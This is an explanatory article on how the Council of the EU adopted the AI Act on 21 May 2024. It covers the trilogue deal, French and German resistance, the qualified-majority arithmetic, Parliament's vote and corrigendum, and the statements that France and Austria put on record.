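# The Council of the EU's adoption of the AI Act on 21 May 2024, and its signature, publication and entry into force

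## How EU governments came to agree on the text

On 21 May 2024 the ministers of the European Union's 27 member states, meeting in Brussels as the Council of the European Union, approved the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament had voted for it on 13 March, so the ministers' vote completed the legislative procedure, leaving only signature and publication. The Act binds companies in a market of about 450 million people. It also applies to providers elsewhere when the output of their systems is used in the EU, as the European Parliament explains in *Artificial intelligence act*. The Council's press release that day, *AI Act* (2024), called the law the first of its kind in the world and said that it could set a global standard.

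The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Police may use real-time biometric identification in public places only in defined exceptional cases. Systems in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement count as high-risk, and their providers must meet requirements on risk management, training data and testing. Lighter transparency duties cover deepfakes and other synthetic content. General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, have their own rules. The Belgian chair of the Council summarised these for the governments in January 2024 in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Every provider of such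 a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The initial threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used in training. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

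### The institutions and their confusable names

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council decide on them together. Each government sends one minister to the Council, and the governments take turns holding its presidency, which means chairing it for six months. Spain held the presidency in late 2023 and Belgium in early 2024. Before a proposed law reaches the ministers, the member states' ambassadors to the EU work through it in a committee called Coreper.

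Two other bodies have nearly the same name as the Council. The European Council brings together the heads of state or government, who set the EU's political direction but do not pass laws. Early in the AI Act's history, in October 2020, these leaders asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, based in Strasbourg and separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024, shortly before the EU vote, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU leaders give final go-ahead for AI act* (2024).

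Several reports of the vote named the wrong body. Digital Watch's *European Council gives final approval to EU AI Act*, for example, makes the mistake in both its headline and its first sentence. The Council of the EU's official *Voting result* (2024) lists the meeting as the 4024th of the Council of the European Union, in its transport, telecommunications and energy formation.

### A deal before the votes

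The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council examine it in up to three readings, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text. More than 85% of laws pass at the first reading, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*.

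That figure is so high because the institutions bargain before they vote. Negotiators for Parliament and the presidency meet, with the Commission present, in closed sessions called trilogues. Once they have a text, Coreper checks whether the governments accept it. The presidency then writes to Parliament, promising that the Council will approve the text unchanged if Parliament adopts it at first reading. This is called a first-reading agreement. Because the formal votes come after the bargaining, the AI Act was in far more danger of failing in January 2024 than in May.

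The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council unanimously adopted its negotiating position, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022. Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue took place the same day. By the end of October, four rounds had dealt with the less controversial parts, including measures to support innovation and the method for classifying systems as high-risk. General-purpose models, governance, the bans and police use were still unresolved.

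In November the talks on models broke down. France and Germany wanted the planned rules for "foundation models" (roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models) withdrawn, arguing that they would hurt home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told the IAPP that as they left the room he would have put the chance of success at 10% at most (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). The December compromise set transparency rules for all models and further duties for those with systemic risk. The Council's timeline dates the agreement to 9 December 2023, the usual date, but the presidency wrote that the final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December.

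### The dispute of January 2024

The political agreement covered the main points but left much drafting to do. Officials spent January bringing the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, into line with the articles. On 24 January the Belgian presidency presented the complete text to the governments' experts. Most delegations kept their reservations because they had not had time to analyse it, according to Luca Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the file for the news site Euractiv. Thomas Mangin reported in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that some complained of inconsistent definitions or asked what the text meant for open-source software. The ambassadors were due to decide on 2 February.

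France was the main opponent. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) identifies two remaining French complaints: the duty to disclose training content was too broad, and the threshold for systemic risk was so low that too many models would fall under the stricter rules. The Council had entered the December talks asking for a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the figure eventually agreed, while Parliament had wanted a figure lower than the one agreed. A French official said that Paris wanted to reopen the trilogue, according to a Politico report cited in Pinsent Masons' *Why EU lawmakers won't allow the AI Act to fall*. The French government was divided. Bertuzzi found the economy ministry on one side and the culture and interior ministries on the other. The culture ministry wanted protection for rightsholders, and the interior ministry was content with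 the exceptions for police.

Germany's resistance came from one party in its three-party coalition. The Social Democrats and the Greens backed the deal, but the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, held out for lighter rules, and by 29 January the Chancellery had intervened, as Table.Media reported in *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). Some German representatives said they objected to the lack of a full ban on biometric surveillance. In *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024), the digital-rights network EDRi found no evidence that Germany had fought for such a ban and pointed to leaked documents suggesting that its real objection was to the rules on models.

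Italy had joined France and Germany in asking for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on models, but it had no leading AI start-up to defend and pressed the point less. Press reports in January also grouped Austria with the countries that wanted softer rules for models. However, *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024), Austria's statement for the minutes of 2 February, does not ask for softer rules and objects that the Act is too permissive on biometric identification, data protection and consumer protection. Austria may have held both objections and recorded only one, but on the written evidence an amendment that satisfied France would not have addressed Austria's concerns, which made the four countries hard to keep together as a group.

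### Who could have blocked the Act

The Council of the EU decides on files like the AI Act by qualified majority. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents representing more than 35% of the population can therefore defeat a proposal, but only if they include at least four member states. If three or fewer oppose it, the qualified majority counts as reached, whatever their share of the population. This rule, set out in Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), prevents three large countries from blocking all the others.

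The Council sets each country's population share every year. For 2024, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) gave Germany 18.72%, France 15.11%, Italy 13.25% and Austria 2.02%. The table shows what would have happened if different groups of governments had withheld their votes and all the others had voted in favour.

| Not in favour | States | Their share of population | Share in favour | Result |
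|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany | 2 | 33.83% | 66.17% | Act passes |
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 47.08% | 52.92% | Act passes |
| France, Germany, Italy, Austria | 4 | 49.10% | 50.90% | Act fails |
| France, Italy, Austria | 3 | 30.38% | 69.62% | Act passes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Romania | 4 | 34.61% | 65.39% | Act passes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Poland | 4 | 38.75% | 61.25% | Act fails |

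In the second row, the Act passes without the support of France, Germany and Italy. They have almost half the EU's people, and the other 24 states fall well short of 65%, but it takes at least four governments to block the Act. Adding Austria would block it, even though Austria adds only two percentage points, because it is the fourth government. Malta, with 0.12%, would have had the same effect.

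Without Germany, the difficulty would have been population rather than the number of states. France, Italy and Austria would have needed more than 4.62 additional percentage points of the EU's population to pass the threshold. Only Spain and Poland were big enough to supply that alone, and Spain had chaired the negotiations that produced the deal. Adding Romania, the next largest, would have left the group just under the threshold.

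These governments could block the text by abstaining. Only votes in favour count towards the 65% threshold, which is a share of the whole EU population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An abstaining government also counts as one of the four needed to block the text. This mattered for Germany, whose coalition might well have abstained if it could not agree on a position. With France, Italy and Austria also withholding support, a German abstention would have blocked the text.

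### Why the opposition gave way

On 30 January Wissing dropped his opposition. The two ministries in charge of the file, economic affairs and justice, announced that Germany would vote yes, as Table.Media reported in *AI Act* (2024). Bertuzzi writes that Wissing gave way because he was isolated in the coalition. Bloomberg, in *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024), quoted him as telling reporters, "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules". He also spoke of a workable compromise and, according to Mangin in *Artificial intelligence*, claimed improvements for small and medium-sized companies.

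Wissing seems to have won only a modest concession in return. According to a Politico report cited by the IAPP, his spokesman said the ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act does not apply to AI in medical devices. In its *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024), the European Commission offered much less than an exemption: an expert group and guidance to avoid duplicate procedures under the medical-device rules.

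Time pressure also weakened the holdouts' position. European elections were due in June, and Parliament's last session before them was at the end of April. A text that missed that date would have gone to a new Parliament, which might have reopened it. Even the KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI industry association, which disliked the Act's definition of AI, asked on 26 January whether failure might do more damage by causing months of uncertainty for companies. EDRi, which thought the Act much too weak, also preferred it to no Act. The Belgian presidency used this pressure. It resisted major changes, refused French attempts to delay the vote and left governments to accept or reject the text.

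Italy decided not to oppose the Act either. It was chairing the G7 that year, with AI high on the agenda, and according to Bertuzzi it preferred to avoid a public dispute. That left France without enough votes to block the Act, and it agreed "with strict conditions".

French officials presented this as a success. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, they had obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. But both points already appear in the Council of the EU note of 26 January, so if France won them, it did so during the drafting earlier that month. The Commission's statement, which was new in the last week, repeated the two assurances and did not change the text. Open Future's verdict that France "backed down" seems more accurate.

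### Coreper's endorsement of 2 February

The ambassadors took up the AI Act on Friday 2 February as item 17 of their agenda. According to the official minutes, the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024), the committee "analysed and confirmed agreement on the final compromise text" and authorised its chair to write to Parliament. Austria, Slovakia and the Commission added statements. The minutes contain no count of votes. Every report describes the agreement as unanimous, and nobody has disputed this, but the evidence comes from statements by participants, including the German economy ministry, BMWK (2024), and Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible.

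Some of those participants overstated what had happened that day. Germany's justice minister, Marco Buschmann, said that Coreper had "adopted" the regulation, but Coreper cannot adopt laws. It had endorsed a text that Parliament and the ministers still had to approve.

The law did not require all 27 governments to agree. The Council would have needed unanimity if the Commission had opposed the changes to its 2021 proposal, because Article 293(1) TFEU applied and none of its few exceptions did. Those changes were large, and the proposal had not provided for general-purpose models at all. If unanimity had been required, a single vote against would have blocked the text, but an abstention would not have (Article 238(4) TFEU).

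The Commission supported the agreed text. Its officials had taken part in the talks, as the Council's secretariat recorded on 18 March in a second note under the title *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), and Breton welcomed the outcome as balanced. Article 293(2) also allows the Commission to alter its proposal until the Council has acted. The unanimity rule therefore did not apply, and a qualified majority would have been enough. The support of all 27 member states on 2 February was a political result rather than a legal requirement. The presidency wrote to Parliament the same day, committing the Council to approve the text, subject to revision by the institutions' lawyer-linguists, if Parliament adopted it at first reading.

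## From Parliament's vote to the Council's vote

After the presidency's letter of 2 February, Parliament voted on 13 March. The ministers completed the procedure 69 days later. Checking the wording took most of that time.

### Parliament's vote of 13 March

The European Parliament debated the Act on 12 March and approved it the next day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release. The Act needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so abstentions did not count against it as they would in the Council.

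In legislative resolution P9_TA(2024)0138, the European Parliament adopted its position at first reading and instructed its President to forward it to the Council. The resolution cites the presidency's letter and replaces the June 2023 amendments that Parliament had taken into the trilogues.

After this vote, the Act still needed a final check by lawyer-linguists and the Council's endorsement, according to Parliament's press release. Many reports nevertheless treated the vote as the end of the matter, including DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). The approval was final only for Parliament, since MEPs never voted on the Act again. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had steered the Act through Parliament, said in Tuesday's debate, before Parliament had voted and ten weeks before the ministers did, "We finally have the world's first binding law on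 artificial intelligence".

### Why the text still needed checking

EU laws exist in 24 official languages, and every version is equally binding. If a definition is slightly broader in Polish than in Portuguese, companies in the two countries may face different duties. Lawyer-linguists, who specialise in drafting and comparing the language versions, work to prevent this.

According to the European Parliament's (2020) handbook on the ordinary legislative procedure, the lawyer-linguists first merge the negotiated changes into the Commission's proposal, in the language of the negotiations, and send the result to the translators. They then revise the version in that language against the EU's drafting rules, consulting the negotiators and national experts where necessary. Finally, they bring the other language versions into line with it. The work usually takes eight weeks from the date of Coreper's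 letter. It normally comes before the plenary vote, because in principle nobody changes a text after Parliament has voted on it.

For the AI Act, eight weeks would have ended on 29 March, but Parliament voted on day 40. Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) reported that the EU's legal experts had not yet translated or validated the version put to the vote. The handbook allows a check after the vote only in exceptional circumstances and warns that a check at that stage normally takes much longer.

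Parliament probably voted in March because of the election calendar. The corrected text did not appear until 16 April, six days before Parliament's last session before the elections opened. If MEPs had waited for it, they would have had only that session in which to vote. The March vote settled the substance and left only corrections for April.

### The corrigendum of April

Parliament published the corrections as a corrigendum, a formal correction of a text it had already adopted. The word suggests that somebody had discovered a mistake after the vote, but Parliament had planned this step all along: its press release of 13 March mentioned the "corrigendum procedure". (The EU also issues corrigenda to laws after publication, which is a separate matter.)

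According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the document corrected errors in language and numbering and fixed references so that they would be right when the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Many duties in the Act depend on a reference to another article or annex, and a wrong reference can leave the scope of a duty unclear. IAPP's *Corrected text of EU AI Act released* (2024) described the correction as a requirement before the Act could take full effect.

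The procedure came from Rule 241 of Parliament's rules of procedure at the time (European Parliament, 2023). If Parliament has agreed the text with other institutions, its President must first obtain their consent to the corrections. The committee responsible then examines the draft and passes it on only if satisfied that the text contains an error and that the proposed wording properly corrects it. The lawyer-linguists therefore had no authority to change the policy. After the committee stage, Parliament announces the corrigendum at its next session. It counts as approved unless a political group, or a minimum number of MEPs, asks for a vote within 24 hours.

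The internal market and civil liberties committees, which had shared responsibility for the AI Act, dealt with the corrigendum on the morning of 18 April. The European Parliament's *Forslag til dagsorden* (2024), the Danish version of the draft agenda, set aside 15 minutes for the whole meeting and listed the AI Act as the only substantive item. Parliament's last session before the elections opened on 22 April, and the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2024) for that day include an item for corrigenda under Rule 241.

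Nobody asked for a vote. Without such a request, the revised version counted as adopted by Parliament, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024) by the German internet industry association eco. Agence Europe dates the approval to Wednesday 24 April. If Parliament announced the correction on the Monday, the 24 hours would have run out on the Tuesday, but the difference does not affect the outcome. Parliament held no second vote, despite the words "approved by MEPs" in the Agence Europe headline, and its only voting figures on the final Act are those of 13 March.

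Twenty other texts that Parliament had adopted before the elections did not get through the lawyer-linguists' check in time, including the regulation on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements. The newly elected Parliament had to approve their corrigenda, and did so only on 17 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament approves legislative proposals under corrigenda procedure* (2024). The AI Act would have been delayed by almost five months if it had been one of them.

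### Why the Council could not correct the text itself

Parliament had to approve the corrected cross-references before the Council voted because of Article 294 TFEU, as printed in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). Under paragraph 4, if the Council approves Parliament's position, the act is adopted "in the wording which corresponds to the position of the European Parliament". The ministers can therefore accept or decline that wording, but they cannot change it when they accept it.

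If the ministers want different wording, paragraph 5 requires them to adopt their own position and send it to Parliament, which opens a second reading. Parliament then has three months to accept the Council's text, reject it or propose amendments, and either institution can extend that period by one month. If Parliament does nothing, the Council's text becomes law. In 2024 the decision would have fallen to the MEPs elected in June. Parliament therefore had to make the corrections part of its position before the ministers voted, and Rule 241 provided the procedure for doing so.

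Parliament now publishes its resolution of 13 March without the articles. In their place is a note that Parliament's position corresponds to the final act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Anyone who wants to compare the wording before and after the April corrections therefore needs the version from March.

### From the ambassadors to the ministers

The Council's secretariat put the Act to the ambassadors in Coreper only in mid-May, although Agence Europe had expected the ministers to adopt it before the end of April. Its two-page note of 14 May (9645/24), the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), reasoned that Parliament's vote reflected the compromise between the institutions and "should, therefore, be acceptable to the Council". The secretariat asked Coreper to confirm its agreement and to suggest that the ministers approve Parliament's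 position at a forthcoming meeting. The text for approval was PE-CONS 24/24, the corrected version of the Act that the two institutions would sign.

The note is labelled an "I/A" item. The "I" means that Coreper expects to agree without discussion, and the "A" means that the ministers will then do the same. Ministers use "A" items to approve decisions that their ambassadors have already settled. These items can cover any subject at any meeting, because the Council is legally a single body whichever ministers attend. Agriculture ministers could therefore have adopted the AI Act, but the next suitable meeting was one of digital ministers.

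The Council of the EU issued a revised note, *Projet de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), on 15 May. It makes the same request to Coreper but refers to statements for the minutes, where the first version referred to only one. France and Austria both made statements, and the change suggests that one of them decided to do so at the last moment.

Coreper approved the item the same day. The minutes of the ministers' meeting and the Council's note on the vote both give the date as 15 May. Unlike its endorsement in February, this approval concerned Parliament's finished text.

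### The vote of 21 May

Six days later the ministers met in Brussels for the Council's 4024th meeting. The AI Act was first on a list of five legislative "A" items, ahead of four energy laws. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024), dated 28 May, record that the Council "approved the European Parliament's position at first reading" and thereby adopted the act under Article 294(4). They give the act's legal basis as Article 16 TFEU, which covers the protection of personal data, and Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the single market.

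According to the minutes, the Council accepted Parliament's position rather than adopting a matching text of its own. Under the Treaty, that acceptance made the proposal law, and neither institution had to vote again.

Press reports agreed that the result was unanimous. JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reports that the Council "unanimously adopted" the Act. Brussels Signal (2024) reproduced a post on X in which Commissioner Breton announced that the 27 member states had done so, though it wrongly credited the vote to the European Council, as Digital Watch did. These news reports and Breton's post are not strong evidence of how the Council voted.

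The minutes are better evidence because they record dissent. Hungary voted against three of the four energy laws on the same list, one on the electricity market and two on gas and hydrogen, and the minutes note this under each. Council minutes record abstentions in the same way. The entry for the AI Act mentions neither a vote against nor an abstention, and this omission is stronger evidence than usual because the same officials recorded opposition a few lines further down the list. The Council of the EU issued the formal voting result on 22 May as an attachment to note 10199/24, which is the document to cite for the vote itself.

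All 27 governments voted in favour, including France, the main opponent in January, and Austria, which attached a long list of objections to the minutes.

### Denmark and Ireland

Two of the 27 countries that voted, Denmark and Ireland, are not bound by some of the Act's rules on policing. These include the ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, with its exceptions, and the ban on predicting crimes from a person's profile. Under protocols to the EU Treaties, Denmark stays out of EU measures on justice and home affairs, and Ireland takes part only in those it chooses to join. Recital 40 of the AI Act applies this to Ireland and recital 41 to Denmark. Ireland is exempt only where it has not joined the underlying police or judicial cooperation.

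Denmark and Ireland still took part in the whole vote. By contrast, when the Council acts under the part of the TFEU on freedom, security and justice, Denmark does not vote and Ireland votes only if it has opted in. The Council then calculates the majority from the remaining states.

The AI Act is based on Articles 16 and 114, which lie outside that part of the Treaty. For data-protection rules based on Article 16, the protocols release Denmark and Ireland from certain obligations in police and criminal matters but do not take away their votes. The ministers also voted on the Act as a whole, so the two countries could not have abstained on the policing rules alone. The minutes contain no remark about either country, and the usual qualified majority of all 27 states applied.

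### A public vote without a debate

The ministers did not discuss the AI Act, but they had to adopt it in public. Article 16(8) TEU requires the Council to meet in public when it deliberates and votes on a draft law, even when it votes without debate. The Council therefore lists its legislative and non-legislative "A" items separately. On 21 May the ministers approved the non-legislative list first, and the minutes mark the legislative list as a public deliberation.

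The public could watch the Council adopt the Act on the broadcast, but not the bargaining, which had taken place in private months earlier.

The ministers' main policy debate, titled "From rulebook to practice", was about how to carry out the EU's many recent digital and cybersecurity laws consistently. According to a Council summary reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), ministers in the debate discussed cooperation with the private sector and whether the rules could support European "strategic autonomy" while keeping the economy open. They also approved conclusions on digital policy and on cybersecurity, meant to guide the next legislative term. The Commission briefed them on the Council of Europe's AI convention, and over lunch they talked about digital skills.

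### Reactions on the day

Petra De Sutter, deputy prime minister and telecommunications minister of Belgium, which held the Council presidency, called the vote "without exaggerating – a historic day", but added that the work did not stop there. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitisation, stressed trust, transparency and accountability. Breton wrote that Europe was "speaking with one voice on AI" and joked that the voice was not cloned. The French secretary of state for digital affairs said that the Act would let the EU regulate AI better while preserving innovation.

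Industry was less enthusiastic. In Bitkom's *AI Act clears final hurdle* (2024), Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital industry association, said that the Act "leaves key questions unanswered" and that its effect on AI in Germany would depend on how the authorities implemented it. By Bitkom's figures, only 13% of companies were using AI, and another 33% were planning or discussing it. Wintergerst wanted the Commission to set up its AI Office quickly and to keep the rules for general-purpose models practical, since they would apply within about a year. The German government had yet to propose an implementing law or decide which authority would supervise the Act.

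Karine Caunes, who directs the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a group that campaigns for fundamental rights in AI policy, welcomed the law as "a historic achievement" in CAIDP's *Council of the European Union Approves EU AI Act*. She said the task now was to make sure it fulfilled its purpose. Amnesty International was much more critical. Its adviser Mher Hakobyan, quoted by Brussels Signal, said the Act "fails to take basic human rights principles on board". He said this on 13 March, in response to Parliament's vote, but the corrections made after that vote did not change the policies Amnesty objected to.

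## What France and Austria put on record

France and Austria both voted for the AI Act on 21 May and had written statements recorded with the vote. France welcomed the law and made three requests about how the Commission would implement it. Austria listed eight objections.

### Why a government that votes yes adds a statement

The ministers had to accept or reject the Act as a whole, so a government that disliked one article could either withhold its vote from the entire law or vote yes and record its reservations. Austria had already taken the second course in December 2022, when the Council settled its negotiating position. It accepted the position as an overall compromise, attached an even longer list of complaints and asked the negotiators to address them in the trilogues.

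Some of those complaints had disappeared by 2024. Austria had found it incomprehensible that the draft did not bring the AI Act under the EU directive on representative actions, which lets consumer bodies sue on behalf of many people. The final Act amends that directive. Austria had also complained that the articles did not settle how the Act relates to data-protection law, which Article 2(7) now addresses. Parliament had also pressed for stronger protections, so Austria was not solely responsible for these changes.

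A statement at the final vote comes too late to change the text. It can still influence the Commission, which applies the law and proposes amendments to it, and it gives ministers something to show at home. The Austrian Parliament's register entry for *Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) shows that it received Austria's February statement from the foreign ministry one day after Coreper met.

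### The legal weight of a statement

Such a statement carries almost no weight in court. The leading case concerned Gustaff Antonissen, a Belgian who arrived in the United Kingdom in 1984 and had still not found work in 1987, when a court jailed him for drug offences and the government ordered his deportation. EU legislation did not specify how long a citizen could stay in another member state to look for a job. But when the Council adopted the legislation in 1968, its minutes included a declaration that job-seekers would have at least three months, after which their residence could end. The British court asked how much weight to give this declaration.

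The European Court of Justice ruled in *The Queen v Immigration Appeal Tribunal, ex parte Gustaff Desiderius Antonissen* (1991) that a declaration in the minutes cannot be used to interpret a provision whose wording does not refer to the declaration's content. Such a declaration "therefore has no legal significance". The Court set aside the three-month period and based its reasoning on the Treaty. Six months was in principle long enough to look for work, but a state could not expel someone who was still looking after that and had a genuine chance of finding it. The Court repeated the rule on declarations in *Administrative proceedings brought by VAG Sverige AB* (1997).

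The Antonissen declaration came from the Council as a whole, so remarks by a single government can hardly carry more weight. Where the AI Act's wording covers a point that France or Austria raised, a court will rely on that wording rather than the statement. The Commission's promises of February 2024 carry no more weight in interpreting the Act, although the Commission can still keep them.

Governments once used statements much more aggressively. According to Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in the EU, the Council's position on the 1995 data-protection directive came with 31 statements, and a 1993 reform of regional funding came with 64. The minutes were secret at the time, so governments could qualify a law in a document the public could not read. The Council's own lawyers opposed any statement that contradicted or added to a law, and they wanted interpretations moved into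 the law itself. They accepted declarations of intent, such as a plan to request a study. In October 1995 the ministers agreed to limit the practice.

By that standard the two statements on the AI Act are harmless. France described how it would like the Commission to act. Austria argued that parts of the Act were wrong but did not claim to change their meaning. Anyone can read its arguments in the published minutes.

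### How the record changed between February and May

Austria, Slovakia and the Commission made statements at Coreper on 2 February, but France did not. The Council of the EU's minutes of 21 May contain statements only from France and Austria.

The Slovak Republic (2024) had addressed its statement to the minutes of Coreper and of "the respective Council meeting", so it evidently meant the statement to appear in May as well. It is unclear why it did not, though Slovakia may not have submitted it again. Slovakia had asked the Commission to clarify the definition of an AI system in line with the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose definition many governments use. The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025. Slovakia also maintained that member states remain free to regulate the purely personal use of AI, because the Act exempts private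 individuals from the duties it places on users. The Council's lawyers in 1995 would have wanted such an interpretation of the law to be written into the Act itself or left out.

Austria resubmitted its February statement unchanged. The Council of the EU's secretariat circulated it on 14 May, in German and without any other country's statement. France joined on 15 May, the day Coreper approved the Act. The first revision of the document, electronically signed that morning, added the French statement and changed "statement" to "statements" in the covering note.

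Austria reused its old text, including article numbers that the lawyer-linguists had since changed. In the published Act, the old numbers refer to unrelated rules. The first revision still contained them, but a second revision of the same date, the Council of the European Union's *Entwurf einer Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024), corrected them, and the minutes follow that version.

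| Austria's subject | Old number | Number in the Act | What the old number now covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions for real-time biometric identification | 5(1)(d) | 5(1)(h) | Predicting crimes from a person's profile |
| No fines for sandbox participants | 53(4) | 57(12) | Codes of practice for general-purpose models |
| Personal data in sandboxes | 54(1) | 59(1) | EU representatives of foreign model providers |

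### France's three requests

France "reiterates its support" for the Commission's statement of 2 February and lists what it understood the Commission to have promised. This put the promises in the Council's minutes, which do not include the Commission's own statement. The promises had helped win over reluctant governments in February, when a source told Agence Europe that an accompanying declaration allowed "some of us to have our wishes met again". The French list follows the European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work and cooperation* closely but not exactly.

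**Coordination with sectoral laws.** A medical device or machine containing AI can fall under both the AI Act and an older product-safety law, so its maker may have to prove the same thing twice. France wanted expert groups and consultations to prevent "any unnecessary administrative burden or redundancy for our businesses". The Commission had promised one expert group of member-state officials, which would also help clarify terms such as "safety component". Other interested parties would be consulted "where appropriate", which is less than France's wording implies.

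In February 2024, the Commission had only promised to create the expert group immediately after the Act's formal adoption, which was still more than three months away. Cynthia Kroet's Euronews article that month, *Commission sets up expert group for AI trade secrets, copyright questions*, reported instead that the group already existed. Kroet also saw meeting documents in which Germany supported the group and asked about law enforcement and border control, while France wanted more clarity about trade secrets.

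The EU went beyond guidance on this request and changed the law. The AI omnibus, the amending regulation of 2026, narrows the definition of a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. The Commission also gains the power to limit particular duties under the AI Act where a product law already gives equivalent protection. How much relief this gives companies depends on how the Commission uses the power. In the recitals, the EU justifies the amendments by citing late technical standards and a heavier burden than expected, so France was right about the problem,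 whether or not its statement influenced the change.

France asked for a template and guidelines for the public summary of a model's training content, which the Act requires to be "sufficiently detailed". It wanted them to balance the interests of copyright holders, who want enough detail to find out whether a company used their work, with those of companies, which do not want to reveal to competitors how they built their models. The Commission had promised a template and guidelines in February, though it referred to all "parties with legitimate interests" and gave copyright holders as one example.

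Before issuing the template France had requested, the Commission's AI Office consulted interested parties from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. It calls the template a "common minimal baseline", so rightsholders can count on the same minimum from every provider, and a provider that has supplied it can keep further details to itself. It is less clear whether this minimum is enough for an author to enforce a claim, and France's request did not define a fair balance.

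France wanted the rules "amended and updated as necessary", especially the criteria for classifying general-purpose models. The Commission had promised only that, when it updated the criteria, it would take into account how quickly the models' performance was changing. Article 51(3) of the Act already requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when technological developments make this necessary.

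Neither text specifies whether the threshold for systemic risk should rise or fall. France had complained in January that it was too low. It could be raised because more models will cross a fixed line of 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper, or lowered because developers learn to get more capability out of the same amount of computing. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 for providers of general-purpose models still used 10^25. This is the least concrete of the three requests, since the Commission could keep its promise without ever changing the number.

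### Austria on policing and biometrics

Austria opens by questioning whether the EU should regulate police work in a law for regulating the market, because businesses and police forces differ so much in their need for AI and the risks of using it. It had not raised this point in its 2022 statement. The Act's legal basis partly addresses the objection, because the EU added Article 16 TFEU, the data-protection article, specifically to support the restrictions on biometric policing. This establishes which powers the EU relied on, but not whether one law should cover both subjects.

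In its next objections, Austria asks for more bans on policing practices in this same law, which looks inconsistent. It most likely would have preferred separate rules for the police but wanted strict ones if the AI Act was going to contain them.

Real-time remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without significant delay, by comparing their features, usually their faces, with a database. An example is software that checks live camera footage of a square. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from doing this in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of listed serious crimes. Austria acknowledged that negotiators had added important safeguards but still found the exceptions disproportionate.

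The Act lets Austria follow that view at home. Under Article 5(5), police may use the exceptions only if their country passes a law allowing it, and that law may be stricter than the Act. If Austria does nothing, the ban applies there in full. Austria cannot stop other member states from using the exceptions, even on visiting Austrians.

Police can also run identification software on recorded footage hours or weeks afterwards. The Act classifies this as high-risk but does not ban it. Austria considered it just as intrusive as live identification and wanted Article 5 to ban it. Article 26(10) does forbid untargeted use and generally requires authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority. It also expressly allows member states to adopt stricter laws.

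**Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.** Emotion-recognition systems infer people's feelings or intentions from their face, voice or other biometric data. Categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups. Austria wanted both prohibited and objected that the Act treats them as high-risk. Its objection leaves out the Act's bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and on categorisation that deduces characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The Act is also closer to Austria's position than the 2022 draft, which Austria criticised for imposing only a transparency duty on these systems.

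The English minutes make Austria's position sound stricter than it was. They refer to the list of "(strictly) prohibited practices", but the German word for "strictly" here is *grundsätzlich*, which in legal German means "as a rule" and leaves room for exceptions. In 2022 Austria had said it wanted a general ban on these systems, with exceptional use allowed under strict safety standards.

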